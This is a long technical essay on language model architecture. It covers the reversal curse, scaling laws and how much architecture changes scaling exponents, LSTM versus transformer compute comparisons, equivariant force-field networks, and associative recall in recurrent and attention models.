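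In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) changed what models had to predict during training and tested whether they could recall facts in reverse. The facts were about invented celebrities. Half appeared in the training data in both directions, which gave the models many examples of how to reverse a statement. The rest appeared in only one direction. A standard model with four billion parameters recalled almost none of these in reverse, while a model with 340 million parameters, trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, got 86 per cent right. Extra training on filling in hidden words raised the larger model's score to 45 per cent. When the researchers never hid the part of the fact that the reverse test asked for, so that neither model had to predict it in training, both scored zero.

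The successful models still didn't seem to store a single fact that they could use in both directions. The representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and a simple classifier had trouble telling such pairs from certain other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned each direction as a separate entry, although their test could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

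Other remedies also leave the transformer as it is:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept intact. For equal compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks. More text alone is a poor remedy, since even trillions of tokens mention many facts only rarely.
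- In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), seeing relations in both orders made a model almost equally accurate in either direction. The failures came from word order and not from a misunderstanding of what the reverse relation means.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and raised a model with one billion parameters from near zero to 50 per cent. They also proved that a transformer with one layer can overcome the curse.

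### Reversal in newer models and in people

The gap is much smaller in newer models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the start of the original article and let it continue. Then they asked about the fact in both directions. Among facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse when it had to answer immediately. When it could write out intermediate steps first, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse direction was no harder for any model.

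This doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training data, because the web may well state many of these facts in both orders. The experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. Still, the multiple-choice results suggest that models often have the reverse link in some form but can't retrieve it without help.

The same study separates storage from recall more generally. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the model with 27 billion, but failures to recall stored facts were more common in the larger model. Part of that increase is inevitable, because the larger model had stored more facts that it could fail to recall. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. Intermediate steps reduced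 that share to 11 or 12 per cent. This is similar to the evidence that people forget mainly because retrieval fails.

Berglund and colleagues asked whether people also suffer from a reversal curse, but left the question mostly to future work. Most people can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it, so human memory for a practised sequence seems to work better in one direction. Yet someone who has just heard that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can name either person when given the other. A language model can do the same with that sentence in its context window, where attention can match either name. A fair comparison would test people long after they had learned a fact in one order only.

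*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Even a perfectly reversible memory should therefore reject some reversals. For example, every sparrow is a bird, but concluding that every bird is a sparrow would be a worse failure than the reversal curse.

### What the objection now has to name

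Transformers have associative memory, and scaling increases its capacity. A longer context window holds more keys and values, and more parameters hold more facts, in close to direct proportion. Anyone who thinks that a missing kind of memory will stop these systems has to specify which property is missing.

The failure to recall facts in both directions is weak evidence for the structure view. It persisted through a 500-fold increase in parameters, as that view would predict, but changes in training then fixed much of it in the same architecture. Difficulty in retrieving stored facts is better evidence, since storing more doesn't fix it. However, intermediate steps fix a good part of it, and they use extra inference compute, which the capacity view counts as a resource.

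The most promising candidate is a link between the two memories. Through attention, a transformer can use a new association after it appears once, but loses it when the text leaves the context window. The parameters keep associations indefinitely but normally stop changing when training ends. In people, the hippocampus records an event quickly and helps the cortex keep what matters. A standard transformer has no operation that moves an association from its context window into its parameters, however large either becomes. It is more useful to ask whether developers can add such an operation efficiently, or work around its absence with notes and searches, than to ask whether machines have associative memory.

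## Scaling laws and whether architecture changes them

Adding Masumura and Taki's hidden state to a small GPT-2 improved it slightly more than nearly tripling its parameters did, but adding it to a newer design helped much less. Neither result shows what the change would do in a model a thousand times larger. Researchers usually estimate that by fitting a scaling law to each design.

### Loss as a formula

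The most widely used scaling law gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, as

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training text. The scaling exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these terms shrink, and the coefficients $A$ and $B$ set how large they are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the values that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022: $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

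For a model with one billion parameters trained on twenty billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of $1.69+0.35+0.54=2.58$. Ten times the parameters with the same text would lower the loss to 2.39. More parameters alone could never bring it below 2.23, because the third term would stay at 0.54. Increasing both parameters and text tenfold would lower it to 2.13.

The formula summarizes measurements and has little theory behind it. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that the formula often fits the data much worse than a small neural network trained to predict the losses. They still consider it useful for deciding how to divide compute between parameters and text.

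Researchers at first misjudged how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured large models. For a hundred times the compute, they recommended a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's group corrected this in the Chinchilla study, named after the model it introduced. They recommended increasing both equally, by about ten times each for the same increase in compute.

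Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small models, a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, and a parameter count that left out the embedding. The embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, makes up a smaller share of the parameters as models grow, so leaving it out distorts the trend. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in transformers with only two layers by counting parameters with and without the embedding.

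Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, a developer following Kaplan's recipe would need 3.7 times as much compute as one following Hoffmann's. Switching to Hoffmann's recipe saves that compute without a new architecture or a bigger budget.

### What a lower loss costs

If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the loss depends only on the training compute $C$:

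$$L(C)=E+\frac{K}{C^{\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Hoffmann's values give $\gamma\approx0.154$. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the true value for current language models is one sixth, or about 0.167. With that exponent, doubling the compute removes about 11 per cent of the reducible loss. Halving the loss takes $2^6=64$ times the compute, cutting it to a quarter takes 4,096 times, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times.

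Suppose a training run costs 100 million dollars and leaves a reducible loss of 0.4. At the same prices, reaching 0.2 would cost 6.4 billion dollars, and reaching 0.1 would cost about 410 billion. Cheaper chips would lower all three costs, but each halving of the loss would still multiply the cost by 64 unless the exponent changed.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change the compute needed to reduce loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute at an exponent of 0.154, 64 times at one sixth, and only eight times at one third. A new architecture that raised the exponent even modestly would eventually save more compute than any fixed improvement in efficiency.

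### What loss leaves out

A model's loss is averaged over many tokens, most of which don't depend on any given skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on carrying digits in a sum, and a model's typical probability for the right answer at those tokens rises from 1 to 50 per cent. The model can now do something it could hardly do before, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.004. For the model with one billion parameters, about 3 per cent more compute would lower the loss by the same amount without any special improvement in arithmetic. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while one ability improves suddenly and another doesn't improve at all.

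Models with similar losses can also differ in what they do well. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which deep, narrow transformers did better on practical tasks than transformers of other shapes with similar losses. In another study they cite, looped transformers matched ordinary ones of the same effective depth on reasoning tasks but did much worse on tasks that required memorised information.

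Loss is a better guide to average performance. Chen and colleagues used smaller runs to predict that a model with 7.4 billion parameters would score 0.384 on CORE, which combines results from a set of standard tests. The model scored 0.387, even though its run used eight times the compute of the largest run used for the prediction. However, an average over many tests can hide the same differences between abilities that loss hides.

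We also cannot use a scaling law to settle Byrnes's claim that imitating human text has a ceiling. Even if a model came close to the lowest possible loss on human-written text, we would still need other evidence to know whether it could discover things that people have not.

### A better coefficient, a better exponent or a lower floor

A new design can improve the curve in three ways. A smaller coefficient $K$ reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. A larger exponent $\gamma$ reduces it by a factor that grows as the target loss falls. A lower floor $E$ would let the new design reach losses that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute. Anyone who uses loss to defend the strong structure view has to show that a better design would have a lower floor than present architectures.

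Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 100 units of compute and the new one needs 20, the gain is 5. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of scale, because a single number can mislead. If both designs have the same floor, the gain at compute $C$ is proportional to

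$$C^{\,1-\gamma_{\text{old}}/\gamma_{\text{new}}}.$$

When the exponents are equal, the power is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. When the new design's exponent is larger, an experiment on small models will underestimate its gain at larger scales.

### LSTMs and transformers

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

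They first took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older one. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of tokens, accounted for a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the network's vectors before each attention or feed-forward part instead of after it accounted for 1.87. No component they tested reached a factor of two.

They then reverted four components at once, which gave a transformer close to the 2017 original. If the separate gains had multiplied, the older design would have needed 3.55 times as much compute. The fitted curves give a figure of only 1.33, although a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7. The researchers suggest that modern parts work best together, so a single old part worsens performance more in a new model than it did in an old one.

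Finally, they trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older recurrent design with gates) at many sizes. The next table gives the exponents they found and the compute each one implies for halving the reducible loss.

| Design | Exponent for compute | Extra compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |
| Transformer close to the 2017 original | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
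| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, of which 3.4 was reducible, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, of which 2.5 was reducible. With these exponents, the modern transformer's advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Its advantage over the 2017 transformer grows by only about 10 per cent over the same range, which the researchers treat as negligible.

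Other researchers had found similar differences. Kaplan's group reported in 2020 that transformers improve faster than LSTMs as parameters increase, because transformers make better use of long contexts. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper scaling curve for transformers.

These results favour the moderate structure view, since the choice of architecture mattered more as compute grew, but they don't support the strong view. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the irreducible loss separately for each design and got about 1.9 for all of them, including the LSTM. So they found no sign that the LSTM would level off at a higher loss than the others. The test was not very sensitive, though, because the models were still far from 1.9. At a loss of 4.4, an LSTM that would level off at 2.5 might look much the same as one that would level off at 1.9.

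### How much the comparison can bear

The transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 20 million. At a loss of 4.4, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1.2 per cent, so even the better models in this comparison were poor at predicting text.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers gave it a single layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried. Training propagated its gradients back only 32 tokens, while the transformer learned from stretches of 128. The researchers left out later recurrent designs and acknowledge that more careful tuning at every size might have improved the LSTM's curve. Developers have spent years learning how to tune transformers as they grow, but hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs.

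The largest claims depend on extrapolating the curves. By the usual estimate, the biggest transformer runs used about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP. The 2023 budget was about 65,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that far and attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 to everything else they counted. These multiply to about 3,360, well short of 22,000.

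The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. In most of these cases, the change from LSTMs to transformers is still the biggest contribution. But the experiments don't show that a modern LSTM would need hundreds of times the compute of a modern transformer.

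If the result holds even roughly, it is hard to divide the credit between scale and architecture. The transformer's advantage would have been modest on the budgets of small laboratories and very large on those of big companies, and without the transformer those companies would have gained much less from their extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may overlook a design that does worse in small experiments but would overtake its rivals at a larger scale.

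The choice of reference also changes how fast progress appears to be. As transformers of a single modern design get larger with growing compute budgets, their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year without any new invention. Their gain over a slightly older transformer stays at two.

### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore hypothesize that current language models all have the same scaling exponents, and that changes in architecture or data affect only the coefficients. Their hypothesis combines three explanations of why loss falls as a power law.

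- Training time: As the probabilities that softmax produces become more confident, the corrections from each training step shrink, and the resulting loss falls as the cube root of training time. In ordinary training, where each step uses new text, this becomes the cube root of the number of tokens.
- Width: A model represents far more features than its vectors have entries, so the features overlap and interfere. The squared overlap of two random vectors is about one over their length, and the loss from interference falls at the same rate.
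- Depth: Most layers seem to make similar small corrections, as if each gave a separate noisy estimate of the answer. Averaging reduces the squared error in proportion to the number of estimates, so this part of the loss falls as one over the number of layers.

With width $m$ and $\ell$ layers, the formula becomes

$$L=L_0+\frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}}+\frac{c_m}{m}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell}.$$

A transformer of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters $N$ grows as the cube of the width, so the last two terms fall as $N^{-1/3}$. The best use of compute then increases both parameters and tokens as $C^{1/2}$. This gives the exponent of one sixth, since $(C^{1/2})^{-1/3} = C^{-1/6}$.

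Liu and Gore tested the formula on the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer families of transformers. It fitted well once they excluded runs with too little training. When they let the exponent for training time vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. Hoffmann's exponent for data was 0.28, and a later reanalysis of the same models gave 0.37. These values are close to one third, but the range is wide enough to hide small differences between designs. The evidence for width and depth is weaker because the Pythia models covered only a limited range of sizes.

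If the hypothesis is correct, researchers can still save a lot of compute by lowering the coefficients, but each halving of the reducible loss will take 64 times the compute unless they find a design outside the present class. Liu and Gore think such designs may exist, and one reason they give for studying the coefficients is that it may help researchers find them.

### How both findings could be right

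Liu and Gore examined only transformers. A one-layer LSTM has no stack of layers whose errors could average out, and it carries a fixed-size state instead of keeping a key and value for every token, so it could easily belong to another class with a lower exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found very similar exponents for their modern transformer and the 2017 design, as Liu and Gore would expect. Architecture might therefore change the exponent when researchers replace recurrence with attention, but only the coefficient when they adjust a transformer.

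The exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers is still below the 0.167 that Liu and Gore predict. The text and the tokenizer may explain some of the difference. Another group that used the same tokenizer found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Liu and Gore also say that their laws apply only to large, well-trained models. Earlier in training, the probabilities are less concentrated on a few tokens, and the exponents may depend on the data.

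This last explanation is consistent with fixed exponents, but it undermines the extrapolation. If very small transformers have not yet reached their final exponent, nobody can safely extend their curves 65,000-fold. The LSTM's disadvantage might keep growing or level off.

### A small change that grows

Liu and Gore expect modified transformers, including looped ones, to keep the same exponents as long as the mechanisms stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested several modifications and found that some seemed to change the exponent.

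In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector. The vector gets longer from layer to layer, so each new result is a smaller part of it, and late layers contribute little. Chen and colleagues inserted a "boundary operator" at a few points in the network, which rescales the running vector and adds back the output of the first block of layers. The model has the same number of parameters and uses the same compute. Its compute-equivalent gain was 1.12 at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 1.25 at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

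They also grew the model during training. They started with fewer layers, copied the middle ones partway through, and trained the copies separately. Together with the boundary operator, this gave a gain that grew from 1.30 at the smaller budget to 1.55 at the larger one. Simply making the network deeper from the start gave a gain of about 1.08 at every scale.

The gains that grow with compute are small. A gain that rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute implies an exponent about 4 per cent higher, such as 0.173 instead of 0.167. Liu and Gore's data could not rule out a difference of that size. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, which would be valuable to a company with a large budget but is far smaller than the estimated advantage of transformers over LSTMs.

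Their experiments also show how sensitive such comparisons are to tuning. The model with the boundary operator showed a better exponent only when they tuned each design separately, and the advantage disappeared when they trained it with the standard transformer's settings. Earlier researchers may have missed real differences for this reason. Poor tuning can also make a design seem to scale worse than it does, which is the main worry about the LSTM.

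Comparing fitted exponents can mislead. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) explains that a looped model uses some parameters several times per token, so its parameter exponent doesn't mean the same thing as an ordinary model's. It is safer to compare the lowest loss each design reaches with equal compute.

### Symmetry in models of atomic forces

The clearest evidence that architecture can change a scaling exponent comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms from the atoms' positions. When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. An equivariant network's operations guarantee that its predictions follow this rule, whatever its parameters are. An unconstrained network has to learn the rule from examples.

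They compared four designs on up to 34 million examples. In all four, each atom's vector is updated using information from nearby atoms.

| Design | What it builds in | Exponent for compute | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles between atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
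| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | about 6 times |

According to the fitted curves, the best design's error was about three-quarters of the basic network's at $10^{15}$ FLOP and less than a quarter at $10^{17}$. The equivariant designs also had better exponents when the researchers measured training time instead of FLOP. This check is important because the equivariant designs' operations are more complicated and use graphics chips less efficiently.

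Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tried to teach the symmetry to the basic network. For every molecule, they added five rotated copies and penalised predictions that broke the symmetry. This took six times the compute per example and left the compute exponent unchanged. In another experiment, they trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 rounds. The rotated copies kept the basic network from memorising the data, but its exponent was still about 0.14.

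The result contradicts a common reading of the bitter lesson, that large enough networks will learn such structure on their own. The basic network kept improving with scale but fell further behind.

The designs differ in more than symmetry, which makes the cause harder to isolate. The exponent also rose within eSEN alone when it could use more detailed geometric quantities, which helps narrow down the cause. However, the models were small enough to fit on one graphics chip, and an earlier study of a different geometric task found that unconstrained networks trained with extra rotated examples could match equivariant ones given enough compute.

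It is also unclear how far this result applies to general intelligence. Physicists know exactly how forces behave under rotation, and that knowledge can be built into a model's architecture. Nobody knows of an equally exact rule that covers most of language or reasoning. The experiment shows that the right built-in structure can improve a model more than any fixed multiple of compute, but it doesn't show that such a structure exists for every problem.

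### Wiring and complicated neurons

Biological neurons are much more complicated than the units in most artificial networks. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built recurrent networks in which each unit has its own memory and performs several steps of computation. They could then separately vary the number of neurons, the complexity of each neuron and the number of connections.

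All three kinds of growth helped the networks predict characters in Wikipedia text, but adding neurons improved performance much faster when each neuron also received more inputs as the network grew. For a fixed number of parameters, the best networks fell between those with the most neurons and those with the most complicated ones. When the number of parameters quadrupled, the best combination tested moved from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

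These networks are tiny compared with language models, so they are weak evidence of what would happen at the largest scales. But they do suggest a problem with comparing animals by neuron count, since the benefit of another neuron may depend on how complicated it is and how many others it connects to.

### Where exponents come from

Whether architecture can change an exponent depends on what produces the power law. One common explanation is that it comes from the data. A few words are very common and most are rare, and the same may be true of facts and skills. If a model learns the most useful patterns first, each further improvement comes from rarer ones.

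Suppose the $j$-th most useful pattern contributes $j^{-b}$ to the loss until the model learns it. After the model has learned the first $k$ patterns, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to $k^{-(b-1)}$. With $b=1.5$, the model has to learn four times as many patterns to halve it. If the number of patterns learned grows as $C^\rho$, the exponent for compute is

$$\gamma=\rho(b-1).$$

A design that learns patterns in proportion to compute ($\rho=1$) needs four times the compute to halve the loss, while one that learns them in proportion to the square root of compute ($\rho=0.5$) needs 16 times the compute. On this account, the data determine $b$, but the architecture and training method can affect $\rho$. Two designs would share an exponent if they learned patterns at similar rates, but otherwise might not. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical preprint, shows that several exponents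 are possible if a model skips some useful patterns and learns less useful ones first.

In other theories, the exponent depends only on the data, for instance on how many independent ways the examples can vary. Architecture would then affect only the coefficients, as in Liu and Gore's hypothesis, but the exponent would differ between kinds of data.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires a power law in the training data. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links and trained small transformers to predict the next step of random walks on it. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, yet the loss still fell as a power of the number of parameters and of the amount of data, with average exponents of about 1.0 and 0.75, respectively.

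They then trained transformers on simplified versions of language. Small language models generated some of the training text, and the simplest version reproduced only how often one token follows another. As the text's complexity changed, the exponent for parameters shifted steadily, while the exponent for data stayed close to 0.5.

This supports Liu and Gore's view that power laws can arise without power laws in the data. It fits less well with their claim that the exponents are largely independent of the data, since 0.5 and 0.75 are both well above one third. Liu and Gore could answer that their theory doesn't apply to such simple tasks, because it concerns large models that have learned to make confident predictions.

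Wang proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would train two architectures on two tasks, measure how quickly each architecture learns each task's structure, and use those measurements to predict which will have the better scaling exponent on each task. If the match between architecture and task matters, the architecture with the better exponent on one task should sometimes have the worse one on the other. In a 2025 experiment that Wang cites, convolutional networks improved faster than transformers on an artificial language with a strict hierarchy, which is a hint that such reversals occur. The convolutional design matched the way the researchers had generated the language, so its advantage may not carry over to ordinary text.

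## Experiments that change recall and keep size fixed

If the match between architecture and task matters, attention and recurrent models should differ most in recall. Researchers have tested this on models with about the same number of parameters, and have revised their explanation of the results more than once since 2023.

### The recall task

In associative recall, a model has to return the item that followed a given cue earlier in the input. The multi-query version asks for several items in one pass:

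A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The letters are the keys and the numbers are the values. Every example uses new random pairs, so a model can't memorise the answers during training.

A fixed-size state must eventually fail at this task, as it must at copying random coin tosses, because it can hold only a limited number of bits. With 4,096 possible values, each pair takes at least 12 bits, so a state of 12,000 bits can't hold more than 1,000 pairs, while a transformer's store grows with the list. The list can grow without limit only if keys can span several tokens; if every key is a single token, the vocabulary limits the list's length, and a large enough fixed state could hold all of it. In theory, then, this is a difference in kind, not only in growth or by a constant factor. But the argument doesn't establish whether a real model fails at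 ten pairs or at ten million.

Attention also needs far more memory while it runs. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that, for a text of about 32,000 tokens, a layer with full attention stores about 500 megabytes of keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one megabyte. The models in these experiments are the same size in parameters but not in run-time memory, so someone who thinks capacity explains recall can fairly say that attention recalls more because it stores more.

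### Where models without attention lose

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (*Zoology*, 2023) trained 17 language models on the same data, using five architectures and 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the models without attention used gated convolution. A convolution mixes earlier positions using weights that depend on how far back they are, not on which tokens they hold. If it looks ten tokens back, it does so in every sentence, even when the relevant name is nine tokens back. The gate then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by numbers computed from the input.

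To find where these models did worse, the researchers singled out tokens that a model could predict by recall. For example, if "Tim Rice" appears twice in a text and the pair was rare in the training data, the second "Rice" is such a token. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between attention and the other designs. At about 360 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 1.98 on them, which corresponds to a typical probability of 51 per cent for the right token. Hyena, a gated-convolution model, had a perplexity of 3.83, which corresponds to 26 per cent. On all other tokens the two models were almost equal, with perplexities of 10.62 for attention and 10.75 for Hyena.

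An attention model with 70 million parameters also beat a Hyena model twenty times larger, with 1.4 billion, on the recall tokens, with a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43. The extra parameters did not make up for the difference in design. Hyena did improve with size, from 5.00 at 158 million parameters, so a larger version might still catch up, but the comparison shows that adding parameters is a very inefficient way to improve recall.

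Earlier laboratory tests had missed the problem because each input contained only one question, always in the same place, and the tests used fewer than 50 different tokens. With many questions per input and 8,192 different tokens, two-layer attention models recalled everything at a width of 64, for inputs of 64 to 512 tokens. The gated-convolution models exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the input. The width needed for recall therefore appeared to grow with input length for gated convolutions but not for attention.

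The researchers then added attention to three layers of a simple gated-convolution model and varied which tokens could use it. All the models in the next table have about 360 million parameters.

| Model | Perplexity on recall tokens | Overall perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gated convolution only | 5.98 | 11.01 |
| With attention at random tokens | 6.17 | 12.94 |
| With attention at tokens that had already occurred | 2.35 | 9.54 |
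| With attention at all tokens | 1.95 | 8.59 |
| Attention only | 1.98 | 9.44 |

Attention at random tokens did not help, but attention at the tokens most likely to need recall closed most of the gap. This is better evidence than the 82 per cent figure that recall caused the gap, since that figure only shows where the gap lay. The model with three full attention layers also did better overall than the pure attention model and used 18 per cent fewer operations.

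### Reading the text twice

A recurrent model has to keep or discard information before later input shows what is needed. If it reads a long article about Galileo and then the question "When did Galileo move to Florence?", it must already have stored the date to answer correctly. If the question comes first, the model can store the date when it appears and ignore the rest.

In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) studied this with a simpler problem, finding the items that two lists share. A model that reads the input once has to store the first list and compare the second with it, so it needs less memory when the shorter list comes first. The researchers proved that if the input appears twice, one type of recurrent model needs only enough memory for the shorter list, whichever list comes first. They also proved that gated convolutions do not get this saving from repetition.

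Giving 16 existing recurrent models each document and question twice raised their average accuracy by 11.0 points on six tasks that involve finding information in a text, but the transformers tested gained nearly as much. The models below each have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens of the same data.

| Model | Accuracy after one reading | Accuracy after two readings |
|---|---|---|
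| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% |
| Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% |
| Based, a recurrent model with a larger state | 40.3% | 51.8% |

Mamba came close to the transformer's original score by reading everything twice, which uses more inference compute to improve recall. But when both models read twice, the gap shrank only from 13.1 points to 11.3, so most of the benefit came from something that helps both architectures rather than from fixing the recurrent model's particular weakness.

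More parameters and training text helped Mamba less than one might expect. A version with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, scored only 42.8 per cent after one reading. Mamba-2, a later design with a larger state, scored 48.9 per cent with slightly fewer parameters and the same amount of training text.

The researchers again made up for much of the missing memory by changing how the model reads. They built a recurrent model that processes the prompt in both directions before it answers. It reached 99 per cent of a transformer's average quality at 360 million parameters and 96 per cent at 1.3 billion.

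### Training problems that look like limits

Some of the recurrent models may have failed because researchers trained them badly. To test this, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments in which they varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Attention models worked well over a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates but nearly perfectly in a narrow range that a coarse search could miss.

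In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues had tried four learning rates for each design. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba learned to recall from inputs much longer than its width. The supposed rule that width must match input length was therefore partly a result of poor tuning, at least for Mamba. Hyena still did much worse than attention at small widths.

The shape of a model mattered too. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained models to copy a string of tokens:

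| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

A wide version of Mamba copies perfectly, but a deep version with the same number of parameters does not, so testing only the deep version would suggest that Mamba can't copy. Width helps because it enlarges each layer's state, whereas extra depth adds layers without enlarging their states.

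A single layer of attention scored 2 per cent on the recall task, and extra width didn't help, while a single layer of Mamba scored 99 per cent. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours, raised one-layer attention to 99 per cent as well. This fits the usual explanation of induction heads, in which something has to link each value to the key before it so that attention can find the value. Recall in a transformer therefore comes from attention combined with another operation.

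Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the architectures differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can represent. This is reasonable for the lengths they tested, but too strong as a general claim, because the counting argument holds for any fixed state.

### Recall that ordinary training doesn't teach

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much a fixed state can hold and how much of it trained language models use. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which allows a model to add all its keys and values into one table:

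$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^T,\qquad o_t=S_t^Tq_t.$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query at token $t$, $S_t$ is the table and $o_t$ is what the model recalls. This is the same sum of products that can hold facts in a model's parameters, except that the model writes it while reading. The table stays the same size, so similar keys interfere. Newer versions reduce the interference by letting old entries fade or, as in DeltaNet, by correcting what the table returns for the current key. Gated DeltaNet does both.

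With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a model could recall about one pair for every 32 entries in its state, so a state with 1,024 entries held about 32 pairs. Recall hardly changed when the state stayed the same size and the parameter count varied from 0.27 million to 4.4 million. Recall therefore depends on the capacity of the state rather than on the parameter count, which is what people usually mean by a model's size.

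The limit is also far below what the number of bits alone would allow. A pair that needs 12 bits takes up 32 entries, or 512 bits at 16 bits per entry. Even so, a single layer of the size used in a small language model should hold about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained such layers directly on recall and gave them 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs, and the plain version recalled 3,018.

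Language models with 340 million parameters used much less of this capacity after ordinary training on 15 billion tokens. The researchers showed each model a passage twice and measured how well it predicted each token of the second copy from the correct tokens before it. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4 per cent of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56 per cent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did about as well as it would have without the first copy.

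After further training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8 per cent at 4,096 tokens with the same architecture and state size, so its state had already been large enough. A memory that grows with the text doesn't guarantee recall either. The transformer has such a memory, and it became perfect at 4,096 tokens but fell to 3 per cent at 8,192, beyond the lengths it had trained on. DeltaNet still reached 62 per cent at 16,384 tokens.

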